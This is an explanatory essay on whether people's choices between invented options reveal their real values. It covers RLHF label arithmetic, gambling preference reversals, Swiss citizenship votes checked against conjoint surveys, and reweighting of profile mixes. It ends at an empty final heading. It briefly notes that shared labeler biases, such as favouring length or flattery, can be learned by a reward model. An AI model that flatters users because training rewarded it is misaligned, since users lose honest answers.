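# Do human judgments on artificial or unusual comparisons reflect people's real values?

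## How comparisons are turned into a record of values

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people value by asking them to choose between options. Economists use it to put a price on goods that aren't sold in markets, political scientists to learn which traits voters look for, psychologists to study moral judgment, and AI developers to train chatbots. The options are often invented, such as a fictional candidate, a hypothetical accident, or a reply generated for the comparison. People answer such questions readily, but their answers may not match what they would do if the choice were real, what they would answer next month, or what they would endorse after seeing the result. Researchers in several fields have spent decades trying to measure how well they match.

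Chatbot training uses a formula to turn people's comparisons of replies into a machine's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The warm reply (A) opens with sympathy, then suggests one quick practice run and the one or two points most worth remembering, and tells the user it's fine to rest. The blunt reply (B) only gives instructions: practice the slides a few times, get some sleep, "stop overthinking it". Neither contains a mistake, so a person, not an answer key, has to decide which is better.

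### From a click to a trained chatbot

A labeler is a person whom a developer pays to judge AI outputs. The labeler sees a prompt with two replies, A and B, side by side (a response pair) and marks the better one. The answer format varies. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, common in early work, with no midpoint. Developers usually discard the degree of preference and keep only which reply won, so the record is the same whether the labeler found A slightly better or found B appalling.

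Next, the developer trains a reward model on many thousands of these records. A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a small added part that outputs one number, a prediction of how good people would find a given reply. Finally, the chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If labelers mostly pick A in pairs like this one, the finished chatbot will tend to be warm with panicking users, including users with problems no labeler read about.

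The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer. About an hour of this work was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general text requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was over 100 times larger.

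The method is good at producing text that labelers like, but what else it produces is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to human values in some broader sense. Their labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Developers have since added other training signals, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers. Where answers can't be checked that way, preference judgments and rubrics (written lists of what a good answer contains) are still the two dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026).

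There is also some confusion about what a label records. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Labelers may be extending the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any label they dislike. They may be giving evidence, either about a fact (such as which reply would actually help) or about what the community prefers. Or they may hold a kind of authority because of whom they represent, as members of a legislature do. Coyne thinks a lone labeler has no such authority, and that a group has it only if it is representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. Forty contractors who passed a screening test would not qualify. At most, their labels are fallible evidence of the public's values.

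### The arithmetic

The formula that turns clicks into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each reply a score, rA and rB. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

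Solving the formula for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the observed share of labelers who prefer A. If 90% prefer the warm reply, A, the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. Training finds this gap by minimizing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to each actual choice. At a gap of 2.20, the penalty is 0.105 for each vote for A and 2.30 for each vote for B. With nine votes for A to each vote for B, this gap gives the lowest average penalty.

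The formula gives the same gap of 2.20 whether nine in ten labelers always prefer A or every labeler prefers A nine times in ten. The gap is also the same whether the choice matters enormously to them or hardly at all.

Now suppose some labelers are tired. If a fifth of the answers are coin flips, the share choosing A becomes 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and the gap shrinks to 1.52. A still wins. With this sort of error A goes on winning as long as any answers at all are sincere. An error that many labelers share behaves quite differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose half the labelers simply pick whichever reply sounds more assured, and that this is the blunt one:

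| What the labelers do | Share choosing A | Reward gap (rA − rB) |
|---|---|---|
| All judge the replies on their merits | 90% | 2.20 |
| A fifth answer at random | 82% | 1.52 |
| Half answer at random | 70% | 0.85 |
| Half always pick the assured reply, B | 45% | −0.20 |

In the last row the sign has flipped, so the chatbot will learn to be blunt. For this pair, the sign flips once about 44% of labelers share the habit.

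Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of random error. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet the scaling trend that the theory predicted still appeared, only slightly less cleanly. The suggested explanation is that noisy labels need more comparisons to average out. Noise can also make labelers less sensitive to differences in quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that doubling this noise halves every estimated gap in quality but preserves the order of the options. If labelers got a pair right 90% of the time before, they now get it right 75% of the time. Christiano and colleagues corrected for random error in their model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the pair.

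More labels would not correct shared bias, since even a million more would only make the reward model's estimate of −0.20 more precise. Testing the chatbot on the same labelers will not expose the problem either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains an early warning that a good result with the same people shows only that the model has fitted their judgments, not whether those judgments capture what anyone cares about. According to Lambert, known candidates for shared bias include preferences for length, lists and other formatting, and flattery.

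### Why researchers ask about unlikely things

The response pair above is already somewhat artificial. The labeler is not panicking and has no presentation tomorrow. Many comparisons go further.

In a conjoint experiment, people judge profiles whose attributes a computer has combined at random, so a surgeon who left school at twelve may appear as often as one with a medical degree. The profile distribution is how often each combination appears. Researchers can also use an algorithm to construct the comparisons that would be most informative for training the reward model. Christiano and colleagues used clips of things the agent had really done, but selected the pairs on which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed most. In some tasks, this way of selecting pairs made the results worse. Researchers also create pairs by editing a single feature of a finished reply, or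 by having a model write one reply with an instruction in the prompt and one without it. Moral psychologists often use situations that almost nobody will face, such as a runaway trolley.

Finally, some comparisons force a choice. The 2017 contractors could mark two clips as equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. A labeler using an eight-point scale has neither option, so even someone with no opinion records a preference. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

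Researchers make questions strange on purpose, because ordinary cases combine the considerations they want to separate. The warm reply to the panicking user has 48 words to the blunt one's 24 and also gives more specific advice, so a vote for it could be a vote for sympathy, detail or length. If researchers remove the opening sympathy, leave the advice unchanged and ask again, the answer is easier to interpret.

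*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a train driver who can stay on the current track or switch to another, where there may be people on either. Suppose the driver's training covers only cases where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. A consequentialist, who wants the fewest people hurt, and a deontologist, who refuses to steer the train into anyone, will give identical answers every time. Both stay when the current track is empty or has fewer people, and both switch when the other track is empty. An observer can't work out which of the two is driving from any number of these answers, but can from one query with many people on the current track and a few on the other. Because that case is rare, it is better to ask about it than to wait for it to come up.

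A question that clearly separates two value systems may be unlike any decision the person has ever faced. If so, it is doubtful that they already had a settled view for the question to reveal.

### Retrieved or constructed

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose or favor, from revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices supposedly show they favor. Many trust revealed preferences more because people bear the consequences of their real choices. A labeler's click belongs with stated preferences because, although it affects a product that other people will use, the labeler does not have to live with the reply.

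Both terms suggest that the preference was there before anyone asked. On this view people retrieve an answer, perhaps clumsily. The rival view is that people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient. The experiment that did most to start the argument is about gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

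- the P bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1 (worth $3.95 on average)
- the $ bet: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2 (worth $3.94 on average)

The participants, 173 male undergraduates, first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If both answers come from the same underlying preference, the bet a person chooses should also get the higher price. But 127 of the 173 (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

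Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether these reversals were random error. Under the random-error account that came closest to fitting their data, reversals in the two directions should be equally common. But people chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. They weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported preferences just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the pairs they didn't. The proposed explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds.

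These bets used imaginary money, but playing for real money did not reliably stop the reversals. In a further experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash after long individual instruction; six always reversed when they had chosen the P bet, and five sometimes did. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports on 44 people who gambled their own money at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Among the favorable bets analyzed, players chose the P bet 229 times and priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases, or 81%. Nobody used chips worth more than 25 cents, but a player could still lose more than $80.

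It is harder to say what the reversal implies about preferences. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for cash and pressed them to remove the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after learning how a trader could exploit them to take their points repeatedly, and two refused. One student said that choosing and bidding "gave me two different perspectives on the problem". Someone who believes that people retrieve existing values can cite the nine who changed an answer. But the interviewers grew steadily more directive, so some of the new answers may also have been constructed in the interview. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not settle the question, and in the casino paper they still wrote of judgment strategies doing injustice to a person's underlying values.

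Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the constructed view to chatbot labels, with limits. They accept that labelers probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and they worry mainly about judgments of harm, neutrality or emotional support. They also think a constructed preference can be worth training on, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. That seems fair. The gambling effect is probably not the same size for chatbot labels, because people can focus on a bet's dollar amounts when naming a price, and most chatbot replies contain no dollar amounts. But the warning about method still applies, so a developer who asks for scores may get the opposite ranking from one who asks the same people for choices.

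### What to check an answer against

To find out whether an invented comparison measured anything, a researcher needs a criterion to check the answer against. There are three main candidates, but none of them is the same thing as a person's values.

One benchmark for people's real values is a consequential choice, where the outcome really happens to the chooser or to others. Comparing imagined choices with the same choices made for real reveals hypothetical bias, the systematic difference between them. But people also make real choices in haste, in ignorance, or under temptations they would rather not have. The casino players staked their own money on both their choices and their prices, and the two conflicted. Lambert mentions a more general objection from development economics, that a record of what people choose cannot by itself establish what ought to happen.

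Another test is whether the same person gives the same answer on a second occasion. This is good at catching guesses, but it would not have caught the contradiction in one student's answers in the cash experiment, which appear in an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic. He picked the safer bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. His ordering stayed the same within each task, yet the two orderings contradict each other. Consistency can also hide a misunderstanding. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant supportive, will look perfectly reliable. And a person who reconsiders and changes their mind fails the test, even if the second answer is wiser.

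The remaining criterion is the judgment a person makes after seeing the outcome. The panicking user would make it the day after the presentation, and it perhaps comes closest to what that user wanted from the chatbot. But luck can affect this judgment, since the talk may go badly because the projector failed. The user who followed the warm advice also never learns how the blunt advice would have worked. Labelers seldom see the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

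## Swiss citizenship votes and the surveys that imitated them

A choice with real consequences is a useful check on survey answers only if researchers know what information the choosers had, and usually they don't. An election result, for example, shows who won but not how much the winner's age or religion mattered to voters. Citizenship votes in some Swiss municipalities are an exception. Until 2003, these municipalities held popular votes on foreign residents' citizenship applications, and beforehand they sent voters an official leaflet describing each applicant.

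Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, collected the leaflets and vote counts from local archives, finding 2,429 votes in 44 German-speaking municipalities between 1970 and 2003. A typical leaflet gave details such as the applicant's age, education, country of origin and years in Switzerland, plus an official's assessment of the applicant's German and familiarity with Swiss customs. Voters accepted or rejected each applicant by secret ballot, and anyone with a majority of "yes" votes became Swiss.

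Country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from the former Yugoslavia got about 15 percentage points more "no" votes than similar applicants from richer northern and western European countries, and applicants from Turkey got about 13 points more. Being born in Switzerland reduced the "no" vote by only 2 points, and speaking the local dialect perfectly had no significant effect. Some voters must have known things about applicants that weren't in the leaflets, either from meeting them or from gossip. This probably doesn't explain the origin penalty, because gossip should matter less in a big town, and the penalty was almost the same in municipalities with more than 5,000 voters as in smaller ones.

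### The same vote with invented applicants

In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes to test surveys. In 2014 they recruited by telephone a random sample of 1,979 adult Swiss citizens from the municipalities that had held such votes. Each person completed ten online tasks about invented applicants. The applicants varied at random on seven attributes, listed in the same order as on the leaflets: sex, country of origin, age, years since arrival, education, language skills and integration. The analysis included only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the real referendums.

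The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five formats:

- **Single vignette:** a short paragraph describes one applicant, whom the respondent accepts or rejects.
- **Paired vignette:** two such paragraphs appear one below the other, and the respondent decides on each applicant separately.
- **Single conjoint:** a table like a résumé describes one applicant.
- **Paired conjoint:** the table shows two applicants side by side, and the respondent decides on each separately.
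- **Forced-choice conjoint:** the table is the same, but the respondent has to pick one of the two.

The single vignette looks most like the real leaflets. The forced choice is least like the real vote, because a Swiss voter could accept everyone on the ballot or no one. It is also closest to what a labeler does when comparing two responses on a scale that doesn't allow ties. In a separate experiment, students and staff at a large public university in Zurich answered only the forced-choice version.

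For each survey format, Hainmueller and colleagues estimated 21 effects, such as how much being Turkish instead of Dutch raises the chance of rejection, and compared them with the same effects in the real votes. The errors below are in percentage points. The correlation shows how well each survey's weights predicted the share of "no" votes that real applicants received. Weights taken from the real votes give a correlation of 0.58.

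| Format | Mean error | Largest error | Correlation with real votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Forced-choice conjoint | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | not possible |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Forced-choice conjoint, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | not possible |

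The mean errors make the weaker formats look more accurate than they are. Most attributes hardly affected the real votes, so a survey that found no effects at all would still get most of the 21 about right. The penalty for applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia is a harder test. In this comparison, it was 15 to 19 points relative to Dutch applicants. The paired conjoint reproduced it almost exactly, the paired vignette understated it by 5 to 8 points, and the single vignette showed no origin effect statistically distinguishable from zero.

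So a researcher who used only the most lifelike format would have found no clear sign that Swiss voters cared where applicants came from. Hainmueller and colleagues say that format is probably the most widely used of the five in the social sciences.

The forced-choice design got the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants right but exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. The university sample did much worse with the same questions. It penalized German and Austrian applicants by 10 and 8 points relative to Dutch ones and did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants. The students may have answered carefully and reported their own views accurately, but they weren't the people who had voted.

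### Why the less lifelike table did better

Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired formats made people pay more attention. The easiest way to satisfice, or give an acceptable answer with little thought, was to accept everyone, and more people did so in the single formats (70% and 72%) than in the paired ones (56% and 63%). Someone who accepts everyone shows no origin penalty, which pulls the average penalty toward zero. People in the paired formats also spent about 60% longer on the tasks, yet they were no more likely to complain about the survey's length or difficulty.

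This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, and Hainmueller and colleagues say they did not design the study to settle the mechanism. Respondents completed ten tasks, so they judged 20 applicants in the paired formats and ten in the single ones, which gave those who saw pairs twice as many chances to reject someone. A person with a 3% chance of rejecting any given applicant will accept all of ten applicants 74% of the time but all of 20 only 54% of the time, even if they are equally engaged in both cases. Respondents who saw pairs also spent 60% more time on twice as many applicants, which is about 20% less time on each. And people who accept everyone may be expressing a sincere opinion, for instance that anyone who has passed the official checks should get a passport.

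Accepting everyone also doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. In the paired conjoint, 44% of people rejected at least one applicant. If the overall penalty for origin was about 17 points, the average penalty among those people was about 39 points. In the single vignette, 28% rejected at least one. If they had penalized origin just as heavily, the overall penalty would have been about 11 points, but the survey found no reliable penalty. The estimates are imprecise, so this isn't conclusive, but satisficing probably wasn't the only cause.

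Origin may be easier to weigh when a Turkish and a Dutch applicant appear side by side. Voters in the real elections may also have compared applicants this way, because the typical ballot listed four or five. In that respect the pair was closer to the real vote than the single vignette was, even though it looked less like the leaflet.

### Right weights, wrong levels

The surveys were much worse at predicting how often people would say no. In the paired conjoint, 21% of answers were rejections, compared with 37% of ballots in the real votes. Hainmueller and colleagues call the 37% a rejection rate, but in the earlier data it is the average share of "no" votes, and only 24% of applications failed. The other formats that let people accept every applicant did no better. The forced-choice formats came closer, but only because their design fixes the rejection rate at 50%.

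If a survey makes people more lenient toward every applicant, it can correctly estimate how much each characteristic matters but underestimate how many voters would reject each applicant. Suppose 35% of real voters would reject a Dutch applicant and 52% would reject a similar Turkish one. A survey that is 16 points too lenient would give 19% and 36%. The gap is 17 points in both cases, so the survey correctly estimates the effect of origin. But it predicts that both applicants will become citizens, when a majority would reject the Turkish applicant in the real vote.

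The average error in the attributes' effects was 2 percentage points, but the predicted outcomes were off by 16. The university's own news article, MIT News' *Explaining what voters try to hide*, mistakenly describes the method as accurate to within 2 percentage points of "the real-world outcomes". Surveys about money also tend to get levels wrong, because people overstate what they would pay. Reward models have a related limitation, because comparisons can show that one reply is better than another but not that either is good enough to send.

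### Predicting a vote that people might not defend

The paired conjoint did well largely because it reproduced discrimination. Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that about 40% of the origin penalty came from voters using origin to guess how well integrated an applicant was, and about 60% from hostility to particular groups. Their main evidence for hostility is that the penalty varied with local attitudes, which they measured by the share of "no" votes in a 1982 referendum on removing restrictions on immigration. The penalty was about 3 to 10 points in the municipalities where that share was lowest, and 20 to 30 points where it was highest.

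The Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin. In July 2003 the Federal Court ruled against the secret votes, mainly because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and must therefore be given reasons, which a secret ballot cannot provide. The court also mentioned the danger that voters would reject someone just for belonging to an ethnic group. In a 2008 poll, 88% of Swiss voters agreed that naturalization decisions should be free of discrimination by origin. An AI system trained to predict the ballots would learn to rate Turkish applicants lower, and most Swiss voters would apparently object to it even though its predictions would be accurate.

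Hainmueller and Hangartner see a sharp contrast between the poll and the ballots, and they suspect that people give pollsters the respectable answer. They may be partly right. In a 2002 survey, more Swiss respondents favored additional immigration from poorer European countries (74%) than from richer ones (69%), the reverse of how people voted. But the contrast may be less sharp than it seems. A 15-point penalty requires only about 15% of voters to change their vote because of an applicant's origin, and 12% of people in the 2008 poll did not endorse the principle. Perhaps most of the other 88% meant what they said, and a minority was large enough to tip close votes. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were about 30 points more likely to be rejected than similar northern and western Europeans. The poll covered the whole country and the ballots only 44 municipalities, so these figures can't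 settle the question.

### Later tests against behavior

Other attempts to check such surveys against behavior have often gone worse. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, think the Swiss survey had an unusual advantage because it showed people almost exactly the attributes that real voters had considered. In their model, a person gives each attribute a weight, and the weights add up to one. Someone who cares equally about seven attributes gives each a weight of one-seventh. If a survey mentions only two of them, each may get a weight of one-half and so seem more important than it is in real life. Fu and Li also show how an attribute that stands out can change the order of the weights, or even reverse the direction of an effect. Data from existing conjoint experiments and their own new ones supported the model's prediction that effects shrink or even reverse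 as the number of attributes grows.

Surveys and real elections give very different results on corruption. Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, combined experiments that told voters about politicians' corruption. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, but the average loss was zero in field experiments, which informed real voters about real politicians. Condemning an invented politician has no consequences, and it is also the respectable answer. But Incerti warns that the field figure may be wrong too, since the information may have been weak or may never have reached some voters. The true gap may be smaller than 32 points, though it's hard to believe that weak information explains all of it.

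The closest later counterpart to the Swiss study is about hiring. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to take a survey about similar applicants. The 480 who completed it each judged eight profiles, and almost all of them made or helped make hiring decisions.

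A Turkish name lowered the chance of an interview by 7 points in the real applications but made no difference in the survey. The survey also got a much less sensitive attribute wrong. Applicants who had dropped out of college did slightly better in reality than those who had never gone (by 2.8 points, which could be chance), but 5 points worse in the survey. The overall invitation rates were close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey. This combination is the opposite of the Swiss pattern, but the similar rates may be a coincidence because the survey's applicants were a more varied group.

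These results also count against engagement as a general explanation. Forster and Neugebauer divided the employers into three groups by how long they spent on each profile, and even the slowest group showed no penalty for Turkish names. The result was the same when they divided employers by attitude to surveys or by tendency to give socially desirable answers. More attention may have helped in Switzerland, but it did not make these employers' answers match their behavior.

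Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the two halves of the study were too different to compare. The names and photographs differed, and the survey included applicants with much better and much worse grades than the real ones. Only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles (8%) had the same combination of grades, social background and education levels as the real applications. This matters because the weight people give to one attribute can depend on the mix of profiles they see. Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that identical applicants would have made the employers suspicious, and that real applicants also compete with a varied group that no researcher controls. Controlling for the survey's names or photographs did not change the results.

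Pickett is right that the study can't show how much of the mismatch arose because the survey choices were hypothetical. But most researchers who use such surveys to predict behavior take less care to make them realistic than Forster and Neugebauer did, and they rarely survey the actual decision-makers. Two earlier hiring studies that Forster and Neugebauer cite also found a mismatch. In one, employers who told a telephone interviewer that they were open to hiring ex-offenders were much less open when ex-offenders applied.

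In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold review 16 validation studies and find that the results vary widely. They propose that much of the variation depends on how strong the social norms about the behavior are and how burdensome the behavior is. The hiring study fits this idea well, because there is a strong norm against ethnic discrimination and an interview takes up an employer's time. The Swiss votes fit it less well. The norm against discrimination was strong there too, yet respondents in the paired conjoint penalized Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants about as much as real voters had. The difference may be that rejecting an applicant took a Swiss voter no more effort on the ballot than in the survey.

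## Election candidates: how the mix of profiles changes the result

Pickett's objection to the German hiring study was partly that a different mix of profiles can change how people answer. The mix can also change the result even if every answer stays the same, because researchers usually report an average over all the profiles they showed.

That average is usually the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) lists among the most common targets of conjoint research. Suppose researchers want to know whether being a woman helps or hurts a political candidate. They take a profile with a certain age, party and set of policies, and ask how much its chance of being chosen changes if the candidate is a woman instead of a man and everything else stays the same. The change may be different for different profiles. The AMCE is the average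 change:

AMCE = Σ w(s) × [P(chosen | woman, s) − P(chosen | man, s)]

Here s is one combination of everything else the respondent sees, including the rival candidate's attributes. P is the share of respondents who choose the candidate, and w(s) is the weight of that combination in the average. The weights add up to one.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, distinguish two ways of setting the weights. The uniform AMCE gives every combination the same weight, however odd. The population AMCE weights each combination by how often it occurs in the population the researcher cares about, such as real politicians.

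Most researchers use the uniform version, often without discussing it. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed 59 political science articles published from 2014 on and found that 88% used uniform profiles. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. Some articles didn't state the probabilities, so the team had to infer them from the standard errors. The Swiss citizenship survey was one of the few that didn't use uniform profiles.

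### Women running for Congress

De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden (2019) to see how much the weights matter. The 1,583 participants each saw ten pairs of invented candidates for president or Congress and chose one candidate from each pair. The candidates varied on 13 attributes, and every value of an attribute was equally likely to appear. Women did 2.42 percentage points worse than men when running for president but only 0.09 points worse when running for Congress, a gap that could easily be chance. Ono and Burden concluded that voters discriminate against women mostly in presidential races.

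But many of the invented politicians were very unusual. Two-thirds of the Republicans were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. In the 115th Congress, which sat from 2017 to 2019, only 3 of 296 Republican legislators fell into those categories, judging by a pro-life group's scorecard. De la Cuesta and colleagues used that Congress to build two realistic mixes, one of Republicans and one of Democrats, and estimated the effect of being a woman under each. The figures are in percentage points:

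| Office | Uniform mix | Real Republicans | Real Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | −0.09 | −1.98 | +5.69 |
| President | −2.42 | similar | similar |
| Both together | −1.25 | −2.20 | +2.64 |

The result for Congress had been near zero, but women with typical Republican profiles were at a disadvantage, while women with typical Democratic profiles had an advantage about as large as the effect of experience in office.

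De la Cuesta and colleagues say the presidential results were similar under all the mixes because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes in those races. This looks right for Republicans but less clear for Democrats. If people judged about the same number of pairs for each office, +5.69 for Congress and +2.64 for both offices together imply roughly −0.4 for president. The same calculation for the Republican mix gives −2.42.

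The new estimates are also less certain than they look, because De la Cuesta and colleagues didn't show realistic candidates to new respondents. Instead, they fitted a statistical model to the original answers and used it to simulate experiments with realistic mixes. When they estimated the effects directly from the original data, they got similar figures for both offices together (−2.87 and +2.84), but both 95% confidence intervals included zero. So it's still uncertain whether voters favor Democratic women, though the formula alone shows that the mix can change the result.

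The change for Democratic women running for Congress comes from many attributes. The candidate's party accounts for less than a fifth of it, and their position on defense spending for about 1.6 points out of 6. The rest is the sum of many small contributions, so a researcher who made only the party mix realistic would have missed most of the difference.

In a second reanalysis, the mix of profiles changed the size of an effect but not its direction. Peterson (2017) always told people each candidate's party and varied how many of nine other facts they saw. Sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chances by 62 points when each of the other facts appeared 20% of the time, but by only 38 points when each appeared 80% of the time. Neither figure is right for every election, because voters know much more about the candidates in some elections than in others.

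### An illustration with chatbot replies

The same thing can happen with labelers. Suppose they compare warm and neutral versions of the same replies. In casual chats, warmth raises a reply's chance of winning by 20 points. In medical chats, it lowers the chance by 10 points. These numbers are invented, but the average effect follows from them:

| Share of medical chats | Calculation | Average effect of warmth |
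|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 | +5 |
| 67% | 0.33 × 20 − 0.67 × 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10 | −7 |

Suppose the developer collects labels on an even mix of chats, then deploys the chatbot where 90% of chats are medical. Based on the labels, warmth appears to add 5 points, but in this deployment it subtracts 7. The labelers made no mistakes, and all of them might give the same answers if asked again.

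There is mixed evidence that people's tastes vary like this. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing chatbots, gives examples of users who prefer one style of reply for one prompt and the opposite style for another. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Cox and Ooi in which people who looked at screenshots of chatbots found a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it asked for their medical history. That difference did not appear when people used a live chatbot.

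A reward model can avoid this problem in principle, because its input includes the prompt and it can learn to score warmth differently in medical chats. The risk is greater when a developer reduces the labels to a single number, such as one chatbot's overall win rate against another, or uses them to pick one default tone for everybody.

Averaging over people can mislead in a similar way. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, because it reflects how strongly people feel as well as which way they lean. If warmth lowers the chance of being chosen by 5 points among 60% of labelers and raises it by 20 points among the other 40%, the average is again +5, even though most labelers prefer less warmth.

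### What reweighting can and cannot repair

In the illustration, the average effect of warmth differs by 12 points between the two mixes. This is the 30-point difference in warmth's effect between the two kinds of chat, multiplied by the 0.4 difference in the share of medical chats between the two mixes. If warmth had the same effect in both kinds of chat, its average effect would be the same whatever the mix. Statisticians would then say that warmth and the type of chat do not interact.

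Researchers can't assume that attributes don't interact, though. As de la Cuesta and colleagues point out, if attributes didn't interact, researchers could ask about each one separately and wouldn't need a conjoint experiment. These experiments are most useful when attributes do interact, which is also when the mix of profiles matters most.

The best solution is to show people options in realistic proportions from the start. If researchers have already collected the answers, they can weight each comparison by dividing its kind's share in the target mix by that kind's share in the data. With 500 casual and 500 medical comparisons and a target of 10% casual and 90% medical, each casual comparison gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and each medical one a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is then −7, the correct value.

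Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the casual comparisons now hardly count. The 1,000 comparisons give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula for effective sample size. If only 10 of the 1,000 were medical, each would get a weight of 90, and the set would give about as much precision as 12 equally weighted comparisons.

If none of the comparisons were medical, reweighting could not work. The formula would divide by zero, and no weighting of the casual comparisons could show that warmth loses 10 points in medical chats. A statistical model may still produce a figure for such cases, but only by extrapolating from other cases. A reward model also extrapolates when it scores a kind of prompt that labelers never judged.

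When profiles have many attributes, most combinations never appear in the data. Ono and Burden's 13 attributes allow nearly 10 million candidates, but their respondents saw about 32,000 profiles. To estimate the effect for realistic candidates, De la Cuesta and colleagues had to assume that attributes interact in pairs but not in threes. For example, the effect of gender could depend on party and on abortion policy, but not on the combination of the two. They checked this assumption by adding some three-way interactions to the model, and the estimates barely changed.

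The assumption also means a researcher needs to know only how common each attribute is. Without it, those frequencies may not be enough. A developer might know that 90% of prompts are medical and 30% come from upset users, but not how many come from upset patients, who may want more warmth than other patients. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) raises a similar problem for comparisons between racial groups, where researchers may need to know how other attributes occur together within each group.

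Even the target mix can involve guesswork. De la Cuesta and colleagues used legislators' committee seats as a stand-in for their expertise and their election margins as a stand-in for their popularity. They had no data on traits such as honesty, so they kept the uniform mix for those. A developer with records of real chats would have less to guess. Reweighting also assumes that people would judge a given pair the same way whatever else they had seen. Pickett doubted that this was true of the employers.

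### Correcting for mistaken choices

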